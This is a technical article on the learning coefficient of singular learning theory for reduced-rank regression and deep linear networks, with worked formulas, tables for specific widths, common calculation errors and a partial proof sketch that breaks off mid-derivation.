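# Learning coefficients of reduced-rank regression and deep linear networks

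## Reduced-rank regression, deep linear networks and the learning coefficient

Reduced-rank regression is linear regression with several outputs in which the coefficient matrix is a product W_2 W_1 of two smaller matrices. The input passes through d_1 hidden units, so the coefficient matrix has rank at most d_1. A deep linear network is a neural network without activation functions. It multiplies its input by a product W_L ⋯ W_1 of L weight matrices, and reduced-rank regression is the case L = 2. These networks compute only linear maps, but their squared error is a polynomial of degree 2L in the weights. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024), in *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks*, call them a useful toy model for deep learning theory.

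The learning coefficient, written λ, measures how fast the volume of near-optimal weights shrinks as the allowed error goes to zero. In Bayesian learning, λ is the coefficient of log n in the free energy of a model with n samples, replacing the half the parameter count used in classical statistics. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) notes that finding an exact value is generally difficult and requires an analysis specific to the model. *Watanabe's Learning Coefficients in Item Response Theory* (Suzuki, Ikejiri and Kurumadani, 2026) counts reduced-rank regression among the few models with an explicit formula. Miki Aoyagi and Sumio Watanabe published that formula in 2005, and Aoyagi published the one for deep linear networks in 2024.

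### The models and their solution sets

Let W_i have d_i rows and d_(i−1) columns, for i from 1 to L. The input x then has d_0 entries, the output y has d_L entries, and the number of parameters is P = d_0 d_1 + d_1 d_2 + … + d_(L−1) d_L. The statistical model is

y = W_L ⋯ W_1 x + noise,

where the noise is Gaussian, independent across outputs, with mean zero and variance σ². The data come from a model of the same form, y = Bx + noise, for some fixed matrix B. The rank of B is the true rank r. It cannot exceed the smallest width, since otherwise no choice of weights would reproduce B. The excess width of layer i is Δ_i = d_i − r.

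The solution set consists of all weight settings with W_L ⋯ W_1 = B. With two or more matrices, it is never a single point. For any invertible d_1 × d_1 matrix G, replacing W_1 by G W_1 and W_2 by W_2 G^(−1) leaves the product unchanged, so the network computes the same function. The same substitution works at every hidden layer. For example, a reduced-rank regression with 10 inputs, 5 hidden units, 10 outputs and true rank 5 has P = 100 parameters. At any solution, 25 of the 100 directions (the dimension of the space of matrices G) leave the function unchanged.

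When r is smaller than the hidden widths, there are further solutions that no choice of G connects to one another. If a hidden unit's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any values, and if its incoming weights are all zero, its outgoing weights can. Classical statistics excludes all of this redundancy by assuming that the model is regular. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual definition, under which a model is regular if different parameters always give different distributions and the Fisher information matrix, which holds the curvature of the expected loss at an optimum, is positive definite everywhere. Any other model is singular, and deep linear networks with at least two matrices are singular for every B.

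### The volume law

Write w for all the weights together, and let the excess loss K(w) be the expected negative log-likelihood at w minus its smallest possible value. Let V(ε) be the volume of the weights with K(w) < ε inside some bounded region. Watanabe proved that as ε goes to zero

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a positive constant, λ is a positive rational number and the multiplicity m is a positive whole number. This law defines both λ and m. A small λ means that the volume shrinks slowly, so that many weight settings are nearly as good as the best. Lau and colleagues also put it in terms of information: if m = 1, halving an already small error costs about λ additional bits in the description of the weights.

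The region has to be bounded because the solution set is unbounded. Scaling W_1 up and W_2 down by the same factor turns one solution into another. *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities* (Graziani, 2026) makes the same observation about polynomial networks, where rescaling carries the solutions out to the edge of any compact parameter domain. A Bayesian prior doesn't change the learning coefficient as long as its density is smooth and positive at the solutions, since it multiplies the volume near each of them by a factor between two positive constants.

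In the classical case the optimum is a single point where the matrix of second derivatives of K is positive definite. Near that point, in suitable coordinates u_1, …, u_P, the excess loss is close to h_1 u_1² + … + h_P u_P² with all h_i positive. The set where it is below ε is nearly an ellipsoid with semi-axes √(ε/h_i), and the ellipsoid's volume is a constant times ε^(P/2). So λ = P/2 and m = 1, as Suzuki and colleagues show in a short proof. The curvatures h_i affect only the constant c, so a sharp minimum and a wide one have the same λ if both are non-degenerate.

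There is an equivalent definition that is often easier to calculate with. Consider the zeta function

ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z dw,

with the integral over the same bounded region. It converges when the real part of z is positive, and it extends to a function on the whole complex plane whose only singularities are poles on the negative real axis. The largest pole lies at z = −λ and has order m. To see why, group the weights by their loss, which turns the integral into ∫ ε^z dV(ε). By the volume law the leading part of dV is a constant times ε^(λ−1) (log 1/ε)^(m−1) dε, and

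∫ ε^(z+λ−1) (log 1/ε)^(m−1) dε = (m−1)! / (z+λ)^m

when ε runs from 0 to 1. The power of ε fixes where the pole is, and the logarithms fix its order.

### A network with two weights

The smallest singular example is the scalar model y = abx + noise, with one input, one hidden unit and one output. Suppose the true value of the coefficient is zero. The excess loss is then a constant times (ab)², and the solution set is the pair of lines a = 0 and b = 0. Restrict both weights to the interval from −1 to 1 and drop the constant. The condition (ab)² < ε says that |ab| < √ε, and the area of that cross-shaped region is

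V(ε) = 4√ε + 4 ∫ (√ε / a) da = 4√ε + 2√ε log(1/ε),

where a runs from √ε to 1. The second term dominates for small ε, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. Half the parameter count is P/2 = 1. The zeta function confirms it: the integral of (ab)^(2z) over the square is 4/(2z+1)², or 1/(z + 1/2)², which has a double pole at −1/2.

At ε = 0.0001 the cross-shaped region has area 0.224, about 700 times the area of the disc a² + b² < ε that a regular model with two parameters would give (0.000314). Lowering ε by another factor of 100 divides the disc's area by 100 but the cross's area by only about 7. An exponent of 1/2 alone would divide it by 10, and the logarithm accounts for the difference.

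The logarithm comes from the crossing point. If the true coefficient is a nonzero t, the solution set is the hyperbola ab = t, which is smooth, and near any of its points u = ab − t can replace one of the weights as a coordinate. The excess loss is then proportional to u² and the volume to √ε, so λ is still 1/2 but m falls to 1. Substitution by an invertible G, which here means multiplying a by a nonzero number G and dividing b by G, connects all points of the hyperbola. It doesn't connect all points of the two crossing lines, because it fixes the origin and never moves a point from one line to the other.

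### Removing the noise and the inputs

The scalar example ignored the noise variance and the distribution of x. This is legitimate for networks of every size, under one condition on the inputs. Let M = W_L ⋯ W_1 and let Σ be the matrix of expected products E[x xᵀ], which is positive definite whenever the covariance of the inputs is. For Gaussian noise the excess loss equals

K(w) = E‖(M − B)x‖² / (2σ²) = tr[(M − B) Σ (M − B)ᵀ] / (2σ²).

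The noise variance appears only in the factor 1/(2σ²), as Graziani also finds for polynomial networks. Let s and S be the smallest and largest eigenvalues of Σ, and let ‖·‖² be the sum of the squared entries. The trace lies between s‖M − B‖² and S‖M − B‖², so K lies between two positive constant multiples of ‖M − B‖².

Such bounds settle the matter, because a constant factor in the loss amounts to a constant factor in ε. Replacing ε by ε/C in the volume law multiplies the leading term by C^(−λ) and leaves both exponents alone. Lin (2010), in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, proves the general statement for any loss that lies between two multiples of a sum of squares. Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, uses bounds of this kind to remove the input distribution from deep linear networks,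 and the same theorem there covers models that are polynomial in x. What remains is a problem about matrices alone: find λ and m for the function

‖W_L ⋯ W_1 − B‖².

The entries of B also affect λ and m only through its rank r. Multiplying W_L on the left and W_1 on the right by suitable fixed invertible matrices turns B into a matrix with r ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This is a linear change of variables, so it changes volumes by a constant factor and leaves λ and m unchanged. They therefore depend only on the widths d_0, …, d_L and the true rank r.

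If Σ is not positive definite, the inputs lie in a proper subspace, and the data do not determine how B acts outside it. The columns of W_1 that act outside the subspace are then free, and the same reduction holds with d_0 replaced by the rank of Σ and r by the rank of B restricted to the subspace. This can happen with real data, for example when one input column duplicates another.

### Codimension, and the coefficient at one point

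The codimension of the solution set, which is P minus its dimension, gives an upper bound on λ. Near a smooth piece of the solution set, the excess loss grows at most in proportion to the squared distance from it, so every point within a distance proportional to √ε has excess loss below ε. These points fill a tube whose volume is proportional to ε raised to half the codimension. V(ε) is at least that large, so λ is at most half the codimension. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi state this inequality for real analytic functions in general. For (ab)², the codimension is 1 and λ equals half of it, but λ can also be smaller. Lau and colleagues give the example w_1² w_2⁴, which has the same crossing lines as its solution set but λ = 1/4, because the loss is so flat around the line w_2 = 0.

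So far λ has described the whole parameter region. The local learning coefficient, or LLC, is the same exponent for a small ball around one chosen optimal point, and sampling methods estimate it for a trained network. The ball has to be small enough. In the scalar model with true value zero, a ball of radius 0.05 around (0.1, 0) meets only one of the two lines and gives m = 1, but one of radius 0.2 reaches the crossing and gives m = 2. The global coefficient λ is the smallest LLC on the solution set. This is because finitely many small balls cover the solutions in a bounded region, and for small ε the volume contribution that shrinks most slowly outweighs the others. The global m is the largest multiplicity among the points where the LLC equals λ.

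Two 2 × 2 matrices with B = 0 show that the LLC can vary. There are P = 8 parameters, and Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi split the solution set into three pieces:

- W_1 = 0 with W_2 arbitrary, of codimension 4. Where W_2 is invertible, ‖W_2 W_1‖² lies between two multiples of ‖W_1‖², a sum of four squares, so the LLC is 2.
- W_2 = 0 with W_1 arbitrary, which is the mirror image and also has LLC 2 where W_1 is invertible.
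- Both determinants zero and W_2 W_1 = 0, of codimension 3. The matrices of rank one form a 3-dimensional set, and once W_1 is such a matrix, W_2 has to send its image to zero, which leaves 2 dimensions out of 4. Where both matrices have rank one the LLC is 3/2.

Aoyagi's formula gives a global coefficient of 3/2, which is the smaller of the two values and is below P/2 = 4. A network that converged to a solution with W_1 = 0 and W_2 invertible would have an LLC of 2, and someone comparing this with the global 3/2 would wrongly suspect an error.

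### Notation in the source papers

The papers number the layers differently, so copying a formula without converting the indices can easily give a wrong answer. Aoyagi counts from the output, so the input has H^(L+1) entries and the output has H^(1) (one sentence of the paper swaps the two). Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi count from the input.

| Quantity | Symbol | Aoyagi | Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi |
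|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weight matrices | L | L | N |
| Width of layer i | d_i | H^(L+1−i) | d_i |
| Matrix leading into layer i | W_i | A^(L+1−i) | A_(i) |
| Excess width of layer i | Δ_i | M^(L+1−i) | d_i − r |
| Multiplicity | m | θ | rlcm |

The letters m and θ need care. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi use m for a number in their formula that helps select the relevant widths, and θ for the number of pieces of the solution set with the largest dimension. Lin raises the loss to the power −z in the zeta function, so λ is the smallest pole instead of minus the largest. Lin also has a second convention, for systems of equations, under which the threshold is 2λ.

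Aoyagi's 2025 version of the model also has a bias vector in every layer. Together the biases shift the output by a free vector whose d_L coordinates enter the loss as separate squares, so they add d_L/2 to λ and leave m unchanged. The networks defined above have no biases, so comparing the two results requires subtracting d_L/2 from Aoyagi's λ.

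## Computing the coefficient for reduced-rank regression

For a network with two weight matrices, the widths d_0, d_1 and d_2 and the true rank r determine λ and m. Aoyagi and Watanabe published the rule in *Stochastic Complexities of Reduced Rank Regression in Bayesian Estimation* (2005). Liu and Suzuki (2024), in *Learning under Singularity*, present it as a table of cases, writing M, H and N for the input, hidden and output widths. The arithmetic is simple, and most errors come from choosing the wrong case or the wrong r.

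### The theorem and its four cases

The theorem has three assumptions. The network can represent the matrix B that generated the data, so r is at most the smallest of the three widths. The prior density is smooth and positive at the solutions. The weights range over a compact (closed and bounded) set.

Under these assumptions, begin by checking three inequalities:

d_2 + r ≤ d_0 + d_1

d_0 + r ≤ d_1 + d_2

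d_1 + r ≤ d_0 + d_2

If all three hold, the network is in the balanced case, and

λ = [−(d_1 + r)² − d_0² − d_2² + 2(d_1 + r)(d_0 + d_2) + 2 d_0 d_2] / 8

with m = 1, provided that d_0 + d_1 + d_2 + r is even. If that sum is odd, λ is larger by 1/8 and m = 2.

If an inequality fails, parity plays no part and a shorter formula applies:

| Failed inequality | λ | m |
|---|---|---|
| d_0 + d_1 < d_2 + r | (d_0 d_1 − d_1 r + d_2 r) / 2 | 1 |
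| d_1 + d_2 < d_0 + r | (d_1 d_2 − d_1 r + d_0 r) / 2 | 1 |
| d_0 + d_2 < d_1 + r | d_0 d_2 / 2 | 1 |

At most one of the inequalities can fail. If those in the first two rows both failed, adding the reversed inequalities would give r > d_1, which is impossible, and the other pairs lead to the same kind of contradiction. When an inequality holds with equality, the balanced formula and the shorter one give the same λ and m, so either can be used.

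The theorem agrees with the examples from the previous section. In the scalar model y = abx + noise, all widths equal 1. When the true value of ab is zero, the model is balanced and the sum of the widths and rank, 1 + 1 + 1 + 0, is odd, so the formula gives λ = 3/8 + 1/8 = 1/2 with m = 2. When the true value is nonzero, r = 1 and the sum is even, so λ = 1/2 with m = 1. For two 2 × 2 matrices with B = 0, the formula gives λ = 12/8 = 3/2.

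### Widths 5-3-5, for each true rank

For a network with 5 inputs, 3 hidden units and 5 outputs, where B has rank 1, the inequalities are 6 ≤ 8, 6 ≤ 8 and 4 ≤ 10, so the case is balanced. The bracket is −16 − 25 − 25 + 80 + 50 = 64, and 64/8 = 8. The sum 5 + 3 + 5 + 1 = 14 is even, so λ = 8 and m = 1.

The inequalities hold for every possible true rank of this network:

| True rank r | Bracket / 8 | d_0 + d_1 + d_2 + r | λ | m |
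|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.375 | 13 (odd) | 6.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 8 | 14 (even) | 8 | 1 |
| 2 | 9.375 | 15 (odd) | 9.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 16 (even) | 10.5 | 1 |

The network has 30 weights in every row. Only the matrix that generated the data changes, and λ is more than 50% larger in the bottom row than in the top one.

An architecture can move from one case to another as r changes, so the inequalities have to be checked for each true rank. *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* (Drton and Plummer, 2013) tabulates the coefficients for 3 inputs and 5 outputs. With 3 hidden units, the values for r = 0, 1, 2, 3 are 4.5, 5.5, 6.5 and 7.5. The network is balanced for r = 0, on the boundary of the balanced case for r = 1 (where 5 + 1 = 3 + 3), and outside it for r = 2 and 3. The table covers models with up to 3 hidden units, and m = 2 occurs only for 3 hidden units and r = 0.

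### What the cases mean

The conditions are easier to read in terms of the excess widths Δ_i = d_i − r. Subtracting 2r from both sides of d_2 + r ≤ d_0 + d_1 gives Δ_2 ≤ Δ_0 + Δ_1, and the other two inequalities change in the same way. So the case is balanced exactly when no excess width exceeds the sum of the other two, which is the condition for three lengths to form a triangle, possibly a flat one. For the parity test, d_0 + d_1 + d_2 + r is even exactly when Δ_0 + Δ_1 + Δ_2 is.

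The coefficient itself splits into two parts:

λ = r(d_0 + d_2 − r)/2 + λ_0,

where λ_0 is the value that the theorem gives for a network with widths Δ_0, Δ_1 and Δ_2 and true rank zero. Substituting the formulas confirms this in every case. *Singularities of Non-negative Matrix Factorization and their application to Bayesian inference* (2026) proves a rank-removal identity by the same kind of substitution.

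The set of d_2 × d_0 matrices of rank r has dimension r(d_0 + d_2 − r). The data determine that many independent quantities about B, and each contributes 1/2 to the learning coefficient, as a parameter of a regular model would. The rest of the network only has to produce a zero matrix, and λ_0 measures the volume of parameters available for this.

If the outputs are in large excess, with Δ_2 > Δ_0 + Δ_1, then λ_0 = Δ_0 Δ_1/2. This is the coefficient at solutions where the Δ_1 × Δ_0 block of W_1 is zero and the corresponding block of W_2 is any matrix of full column rank. Near these solutions, the product of the two blocks is small only if all Δ_0 Δ_1 entries of the W_1 block are small, so the loss is comparable to the sum of their squares. If the inputs are in large excess instead, with Δ_0 > Δ_1 + Δ_2, the block of W_2 is zero, the block of W_1 is any matrix of full row rank, and λ_0 = Δ_1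 Δ_2/2.

If the hidden layer is in large excess, λ_0 = Δ_0 Δ_2/2 and the two parts add up to d_0 d_2/2. This is the coefficient of ordinary linear regression, which has one free parameter for each of the d_0 d_2 entries of the matrix. In this case the factorization doesn't affect λ, which no longer depends on d_1 or r.

In the balanced case, setting one block to zero attains λ_0 if the largest excess width equals the sum of the other two or is 1 less. For 5-3-5 with r = 2, the excess widths are 3, 1 and 3, and zeroing a block of 3 entries gives 3/2, which equals λ_0. If the largest excess width is at least 2 less than the sum of the other two, solutions in which neither block is zero take up more volume at small loss. For 5-3-5 with r = 0, the excess widths are 5, 3 and 5, so the difference is 3. Setting W_1 = 0 would give 7.5, half the number of entries in W_1, but the theorem gives 6.5.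 The parity rule distinguishes cases where one kind of solution is best from cases where two kinds tie.

When r = 0, only λ_0 remains. It is symmetric in the three widths, so networks with widths 5-3-5, 3-5-5 and 5-5-3 all have λ = 6.5 when B = 0. For nonzero B, the symmetry between hidden and outer widths disappears because the first part depends on d_0 and d_2 but not on d_1. At r = 1, for example, 5-3-5 has λ = 8 and 3-5-5 has λ = 7.

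### Why λ rises with the true rank

For 5-3-5, the two parts move in opposite directions:

| r | r(d_0 + d_2 − r)/2 | λ_0 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 1.5 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 0 | 10.5 |

A hidden unit that B does not require can be inactive in many ways, since either its incoming or its outgoing weights may be zero. Raising r by one puts one of these spare units to use in representing B, so the data constrain both sets of its weights, up to the invertible substitutions by G. The first part therefore increases by more than λ_0 decreases.

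Liu and Suzuki write the balanced formula in a form that makes the increase visible without the split. Let g = d_0 + d_2 − d_1 − r, the amount by which d_1 + r falls short of d_0 + d_2. Then

λ = d_0 d_2/2 − g²/8,

plus 1/8 if g is odd. The coefficient is that of ordinary linear regression minus a reduction that depends only on g. Each additional unit of true rank lowers g by one and so makes the reduction smaller. For 5-3-5, g runs through 7, 6, 5 and 4, and λ rises by 1.5, 1.5 and 1. The increase stops once g reaches 1 or 0, where λ already equals d_0 d_2/2. It never turns into a decrease.

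When the outputs are in large excess, each unit of rank adds (d_2 − d_1)/2 to the coefficient, which is positive because d_2 > d_1. For 3-3-5 this is 1, which matches the last step in Drton and Plummer's values.

A wider hidden layer has a similar effect, since it also lowers g. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012), the paper in which Watanabe introduced the criterion WBIC, reports coefficients for networks with true rank 3 and between 1 and 6 hidden units. The values correspond to 6 inputs and 6 outputs:

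| Hidden units d_1 | λ | m | Average estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 1 | 5.50 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 9.93 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 13.5 | 1 | 13.44 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 15 | 2 | 14.69 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 16 | 1 | 15.74 | 0.66 |
| 6 | 17 | 2 | 16.53 | 0.88 |

Continuing the calculation gives λ = 17.5 for 7 hidden units and λ = 18 for 8 or more. Each hidden unit after the eighth adds 12 weights but does not change λ.

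The estimates come from comparing the average loss under the posterior at two temperatures, using simulated data. They agree well with the theoretical values but fall slightly below them for the wider networks. Watanabe notes that the log log n term, which enters when m = 2, also affected the results. That term can't be the only reason for the shortfall, because the estimate is also low for 5 hidden units, where m = 1.

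### When an assumption fails

The 2005 theorem does not cover the rows for 1 and 2 hidden units in the last table, because networks of these sizes cannot represent a matrix of rank 3. *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation* (2007) reports experiments with 6 inputs, 6 outputs and true rank 3, and leaves the theoretical values for 1 and 2 hidden units blank on the grounds that none exist. The 2012 paper fills them in with half the dimension of the model, d_1(d_0 + d_2 − d_1)/2.

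The later treatment is consistent with the definition of λ used here, which measures loss in excess of the lowest value the network can reach. Usually, a single matrix of rank d_1 approximates B best, and the loss curves upwards in every direction away from it within the set of matrices of that rank. The coefficient is then half the dimension of that set. The theorem's formula gives this value when r = d_1 is substituted, even though the true rank is higher. This substitution can give the wrong coefficient if B has several equally good best approximations, for example when B is the identity matrix and the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variances.

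Drton and Plummer remark that Watanabe's general theory needs the compactness assumption only when the solution set is not compact. In reduced-rank regression the solution set is never compact, so the assumption is needed. The region must also contain solutions where the local learning coefficient takes its smallest value. Otherwise the theorem's λ is only a lower bound.

Drton and Plummer point out that a prior that vanishes at the singular solutions can change the coefficient and even raise it above half the parameter count. Constraints on the weights can also change it. In non-negative matrix factorization, where both factors must have non-negative entries, the coefficient may exceed the one for reduced-rank regression. *Singularities of Non-negative Matrix Factorization and their application to Bayesian inference* finds that the two coefficients are equal when the true matrix has a non-negative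 factorization with r hidden units. The constrained coefficient is strictly larger when every non-negative factorization needs more than r.

### Common errors

People often put the rank of a fitted matrix into the formula instead of the true rank. A matrix fitted to noisy data almost always has the full rank that the network allows, so its numerical rank is d_1 (or the smallest width, if that is less). For a 5-3-5 network with B = 0, this would give λ = 10.5 instead of 6.5. As Drton and Plummer stress, λ is not a continuous function of B, so a better estimate of B does not solve the problem. When the first two singular values of B are nonzero, λ is 10.5 if the third is 0.001 and 9.5 if the third is exactly zero. In a simulation, it is safest to fix r when constructing B.

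Forgetting parity makes λ too small by only 1/8, but it also gives m = 1 instead of 2. The mistake is easy to spot because every correct λ for reduced-rank regression is a multiple of 1/2. An answer ending in .375 or .875, such as 6.375 for 5-3-5, is therefore 1/8 too small.

Applying the balanced formula outside its range can cause far larger errors. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) considers a model with outer widths 3 and 10, two hidden units and true rank 1. It lists local coefficients of 7, 21/2 and 7 at three different solutions. The excess widths are 2, 1 and 9, so the triangle condition fails, and the correct formula gives λ = 7, the smallest of the three local values. The balanced formula would give 2.5. This error is not obvious from the value alone, but it can be caught by checking that λ is at least r(d_0 + d_2 − r)/2, which is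 6 here.

If the largest excess width exceeds the sum of the other two by e, the balanced formula without its parity term gives a value too small by e²/8. When e = 1, the parity term of 1/8 cancels this error, so λ is still correct but m is not. Liu and Suzuki's worked example has e = 1, with 3 inputs, 3 hidden units, 4 outputs and true rank 3. The correct values are λ = 6 and m = 1, but using the balanced case without checking the inequalities would give m = 2.

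As in that example, if r equals any of the three widths, then λ = r(d_0 + d_2 − r)/2 and m = 1, so there is no need to choose a case. Aoyagi states the corresponding rule for linear networks of any depth.

Formulas in papers on related models may use a shifted rank. *The Exact Asymptotic Form of Bayesian Generalization Error in Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (2020) applies the 2005 theorem to a topic model, which describes how words in documents arise from a few themes, with r + 1 in place of the theorem's r. This swaps the even and odd cases, so anyone who uses the paper's parity conditions for reduced-rank regression will get the multiplicity wrong.

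### An independent check

Kurumadani (2024), in *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points*, recalculated one special case by a different route: one input, two hidden units, two outputs and true rank 1. The model has 6 weights. Let a_1 and a_2 be the entries of W_1 and b_ij those of W_2. After a change of basis B is the column (1, 0), and a solution has to satisfy

b_11 a_1 + b_12 a_2 = 1 and b_21 a_1 + b_22 a_2 = 0.

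Since the first sum equals 1, at least one of its two terms is nonzero, and we can number the hidden units so that b_11 and a_1 are nonzero. Near the solution, Kurumadani replaces a_1 with a new coordinate that is zero exactly when the first equation holds, and b_21 with one that is zero exactly when the second holds. Each error in the product is then the corresponding coordinate times a nonvanishing function. The loss is comparable to the sum of the squares of these two coordinates, and the other four have no effect on it to leading order. So the local coefficient is 2/2 = 1, with multiplicity 1. The same argument works at every solution, so these are also the global values.

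The 2005 theorem gives the same result. Its inequalities hold (3 ≤ 3, 2 ≤ 4 and 3 ≤ 3), the sum 1 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 6 is even, and the bracket equals 8, so λ = 1 and m = 1.

Kurumadani obtained the value from a general formula for smooth points of the solution set, which uses the codimension, the rank of the Fisher information matrix and the lowest order of derivative that matters. The agreement is evidence for the theorem, but only in an easy case. The true rank equals the number of inputs, so the solution set is smooth everywhere, and two of the inequalities hold with equality. The agreement doesn't test the theorem for strictly balanced networks, where solutions of different kinds meet and the parity rule matters. The scalar model with true value zero does test this case, and direct integration agrees with the theorem there.

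## Why the reduced-rank formula holds

The formula λ = r(d_0 + d_2 − r)/2 + λ_0 can be proved one term at a time. Block elimination gives the first term and leaves a smaller network whose true matrix is zero and whose learning coefficient is λ_0. Counting dimensions gives an upper bound on λ_0, and a sequence of variable changes shows that λ_0 equals this bound.

### Splitting off the true matrix

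Choose coordinates in which B has r ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and take any solution of W_2 W_1 = B. The first r rows of W_2 times the first r columns of W_1 give the r × r identity matrix I. A suitable invertible substitution G in the hidden layer therefore lets the first r hidden units carry all of B. Split both matrices into blocks to match:

- W_1 has A_11 and A_12 in its first r rows, with A_21 and A_22 below them.
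- W_2 has C_11 and C_12 in its first r rows, with C_21 and C_22 below them.

The blocks A_11 and C_11 have size r × r. At the chosen solution both equal I, and the off-diagonal blocks of both matrices are zero. Close to this solution, the error W_2 W_1 − B consists of four blocks:

E_11 = C_11 A_11 + C_12 A_21 − I

E_12 = C_11 A_12 + C_12 A_22

E_21 = C_21 A_11 + C_22 A_21

E_22 = C_21 A_12 + C_22 A_22

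Since A_11 and C_11 stay invertible nearby, E_11 can replace C_11 as a set of coordinates, E_12 can replace A_12, and E_21 can replace C_21. Substituting into the last block gives

E_22 = C_22 (I + A_21 (C_11 A_11)^(−1) C_12) A_22 + terms with a factor E_12 or E_21.

The matrix in brackets is close to the identity, so C_22 times this matrix can serve as a new block of coordinates, C. The leftover terms do not matter, by a rule that Aoyagi (2010), in *Log canonical threshold and singularities in learning theory*, states for sums of squares in general. If each function in one list is a combination of the functions in another, with analytic coefficients, and the reverse also holds, then the two sums of squares have the same λ and m. The coefficients are bounded near the solution, so each sum of squares is at most a constant times the other. The excess loss is therefore comparable to

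‖E_11‖² + ‖E_12‖² + ‖E_21‖² + ‖C A_22‖².

The first three terms contain r² + r(d_0 − r) + r(d_2 − r) = r(d_0 + d_2 − r) separate squares. The last term is the loss of a network with widths Δ_0, Δ_1 and Δ_2 whose true matrix is zero. It shares no variables with the squares.

For a sum of two losses in separate variables, the learning coefficients add and the multiplicity is m_a + m_b − 1. *Blow-up Algorithm for Sum-of-Products Polynomials and Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (Hirose, 2023) lists this among the standard rules, and it follows from the volume law. The region K_a + K_b < ε lies inside the region where both losses are below ε and contains the region where both are below ε/2. Its volume is therefore comparable to the product of the volumes of K_a < ε and K_b < ε, so the powers of ε add, and so do the powers of the logarithm. Each square has coefficient 1/2 and multiplicity 1, so together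 the squares add r(d_0 + d_2 − r)/2 to λ and leave m the same as in the smaller network.

The blocks A_11, A_21 and C_12 do not appear in the loss. For the 5-3-5 network with r = 1, the 30 weights divide into 9 that enter the loss as squares, 5 that do not affect it, and the 16 weights of a 4-2-4 network. As the chosen solution varies, C and A_22 run through all the solutions of the smaller network, so we only need to find that network's global coefficient λ_0.

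### Sorting the solutions by rank

Now let W_1 be a Δ_1 × Δ_0 matrix and W_2 a Δ_2 × Δ_1 matrix, with W_2 W_1 = 0, and let k be the rank of W_1. A matrix of rank k has an invertible k × k block, and the rows and columns through that block determine the other (Δ_0 − k)(Δ_1 − k) entries. The rank condition therefore costs (Δ_0 − k)(Δ_1 − k) dimensions. W_2 must also send the k-dimensional image of W_1 to zero, which costs Δ_2 dimensions for each of k independent vectors. The family of solutions with rank k has codimension

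c(k) = (Δ_0 − k)(Δ_1 − k) + kΔ_2,

where k runs from 0 to the smaller of Δ_0 and Δ_1. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi use a finer classification, which sorts weights by the changes of basis in every layer that turn one setting into another. For two matrices with product zero, it amounts to recording the ranks of both W_1 and W_2. Two 2 × 2 matrices give six classes, one for each pair of ranks with sum at most 2. At any depth the number of classes is finite, so the codimension of the whole solution set is the smallest one that occurs.

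Multiplying out c(k) gives k² − (Δ_0 + Δ_1 − Δ_2)k + Δ_0 Δ_1, a parabola in k with its lowest point at

k* = (Δ_0 + Δ_1 − Δ_2)/2.

If k* lies outside the range of possible ranks, or at one end of it, the nearest end gives the minimum:

| Condition | Position of k* | Minimizing k | Smallest codimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Δ_2 ≥ Δ_0 + Δ_1 | k* ≤ 0 | 0 | Δ_0 Δ_1 |
| Δ_0 ≥ Δ_1 + Δ_2 | k* ≥ Δ_1 | Δ_1 | Δ_1 Δ_2 |
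| Δ_1 ≥ Δ_0 + Δ_2 | k* ≥ Δ_0 | Δ_0 | Δ_0 Δ_2 |

Half of each value in the last column is λ_0 in the matching unbalanced case. In the balanced case k* lies within the range. If Δ_0 + Δ_1 + Δ_2 is even, k* is a whole number and the only minimizer, and half the codimension is

c(k*)/2 = Δ_0 Δ_1/2 − (Δ_0 + Δ_1 − Δ_2)²/8.

Expanding the square turns this into the balanced formula for r = 0. The parity rule arises because k* lies halfway between two whole numbers when the sum is odd. Both are possible ranks, and they tie for the lowest codimension, which is 1/4 above the minimum of the parabola and so adds 1/8 to λ_0.

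For the 5-3-5 network, the count reproduces every value found earlier:

| r | Excess widths | c(k) for k = 0, 1, … | Separate squares | λ | Minimizers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5, 3, 5 | 15, 13, 13, 15 | 0 | 6.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 4, 2, 4 | 8, 7, 8 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| 2 | 3, 1, 3 | 3, 3 | 16 | 9.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 2, 0, 2 | 0 | 21 | 10.5 | 1 |

In each row, λ is half the sum of the separate squares and the smallest c(k), and the number of minimizers is m.

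The count also explains why the balanced formula gives the correct λ but the wrong m when the largest excess width exceeds the sum of the other two by exactly 1. Then k* lies half a unit outside the range of possible ranks. One of the two nearest whole numbers is the minimizer, but the other is −1 or one more than the largest possible rank, so no second family ties with the first.

Reordering the widths changes the individual codimensions but not the smallest one. With widths 5-5-3, the codimensions for W_1 of rank 0 to 5 are 25, 19, 15, 13, 13 and 15. The minimum is again 13, now at both rank 3 and rank 4. For two matrices, this invariance is the symmetry of λ_0 already seen in the formula. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi prove it for every depth and call it surprising, since reordering also changes the number of parameters. Their proof uses topology, but they expect that an elementary algebraic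 proof exists.

### Why the codimension gives only an upper bound

By the tube argument, λ is at most half the codimension for any analytic loss. In the network with true matrix zero, the local learning coefficient equals this bound at typical points of a family with the smallest codimension. To see this, change W_1 by a small matrix X_1 and W_2 by X_2. To first order, the product changes by W_2 X_1 + X_2 W_1. If W_1 has rank k and W_2 has rank l, these changes fill a space of dimension

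kΔ_2 + lΔ_0 − kl,

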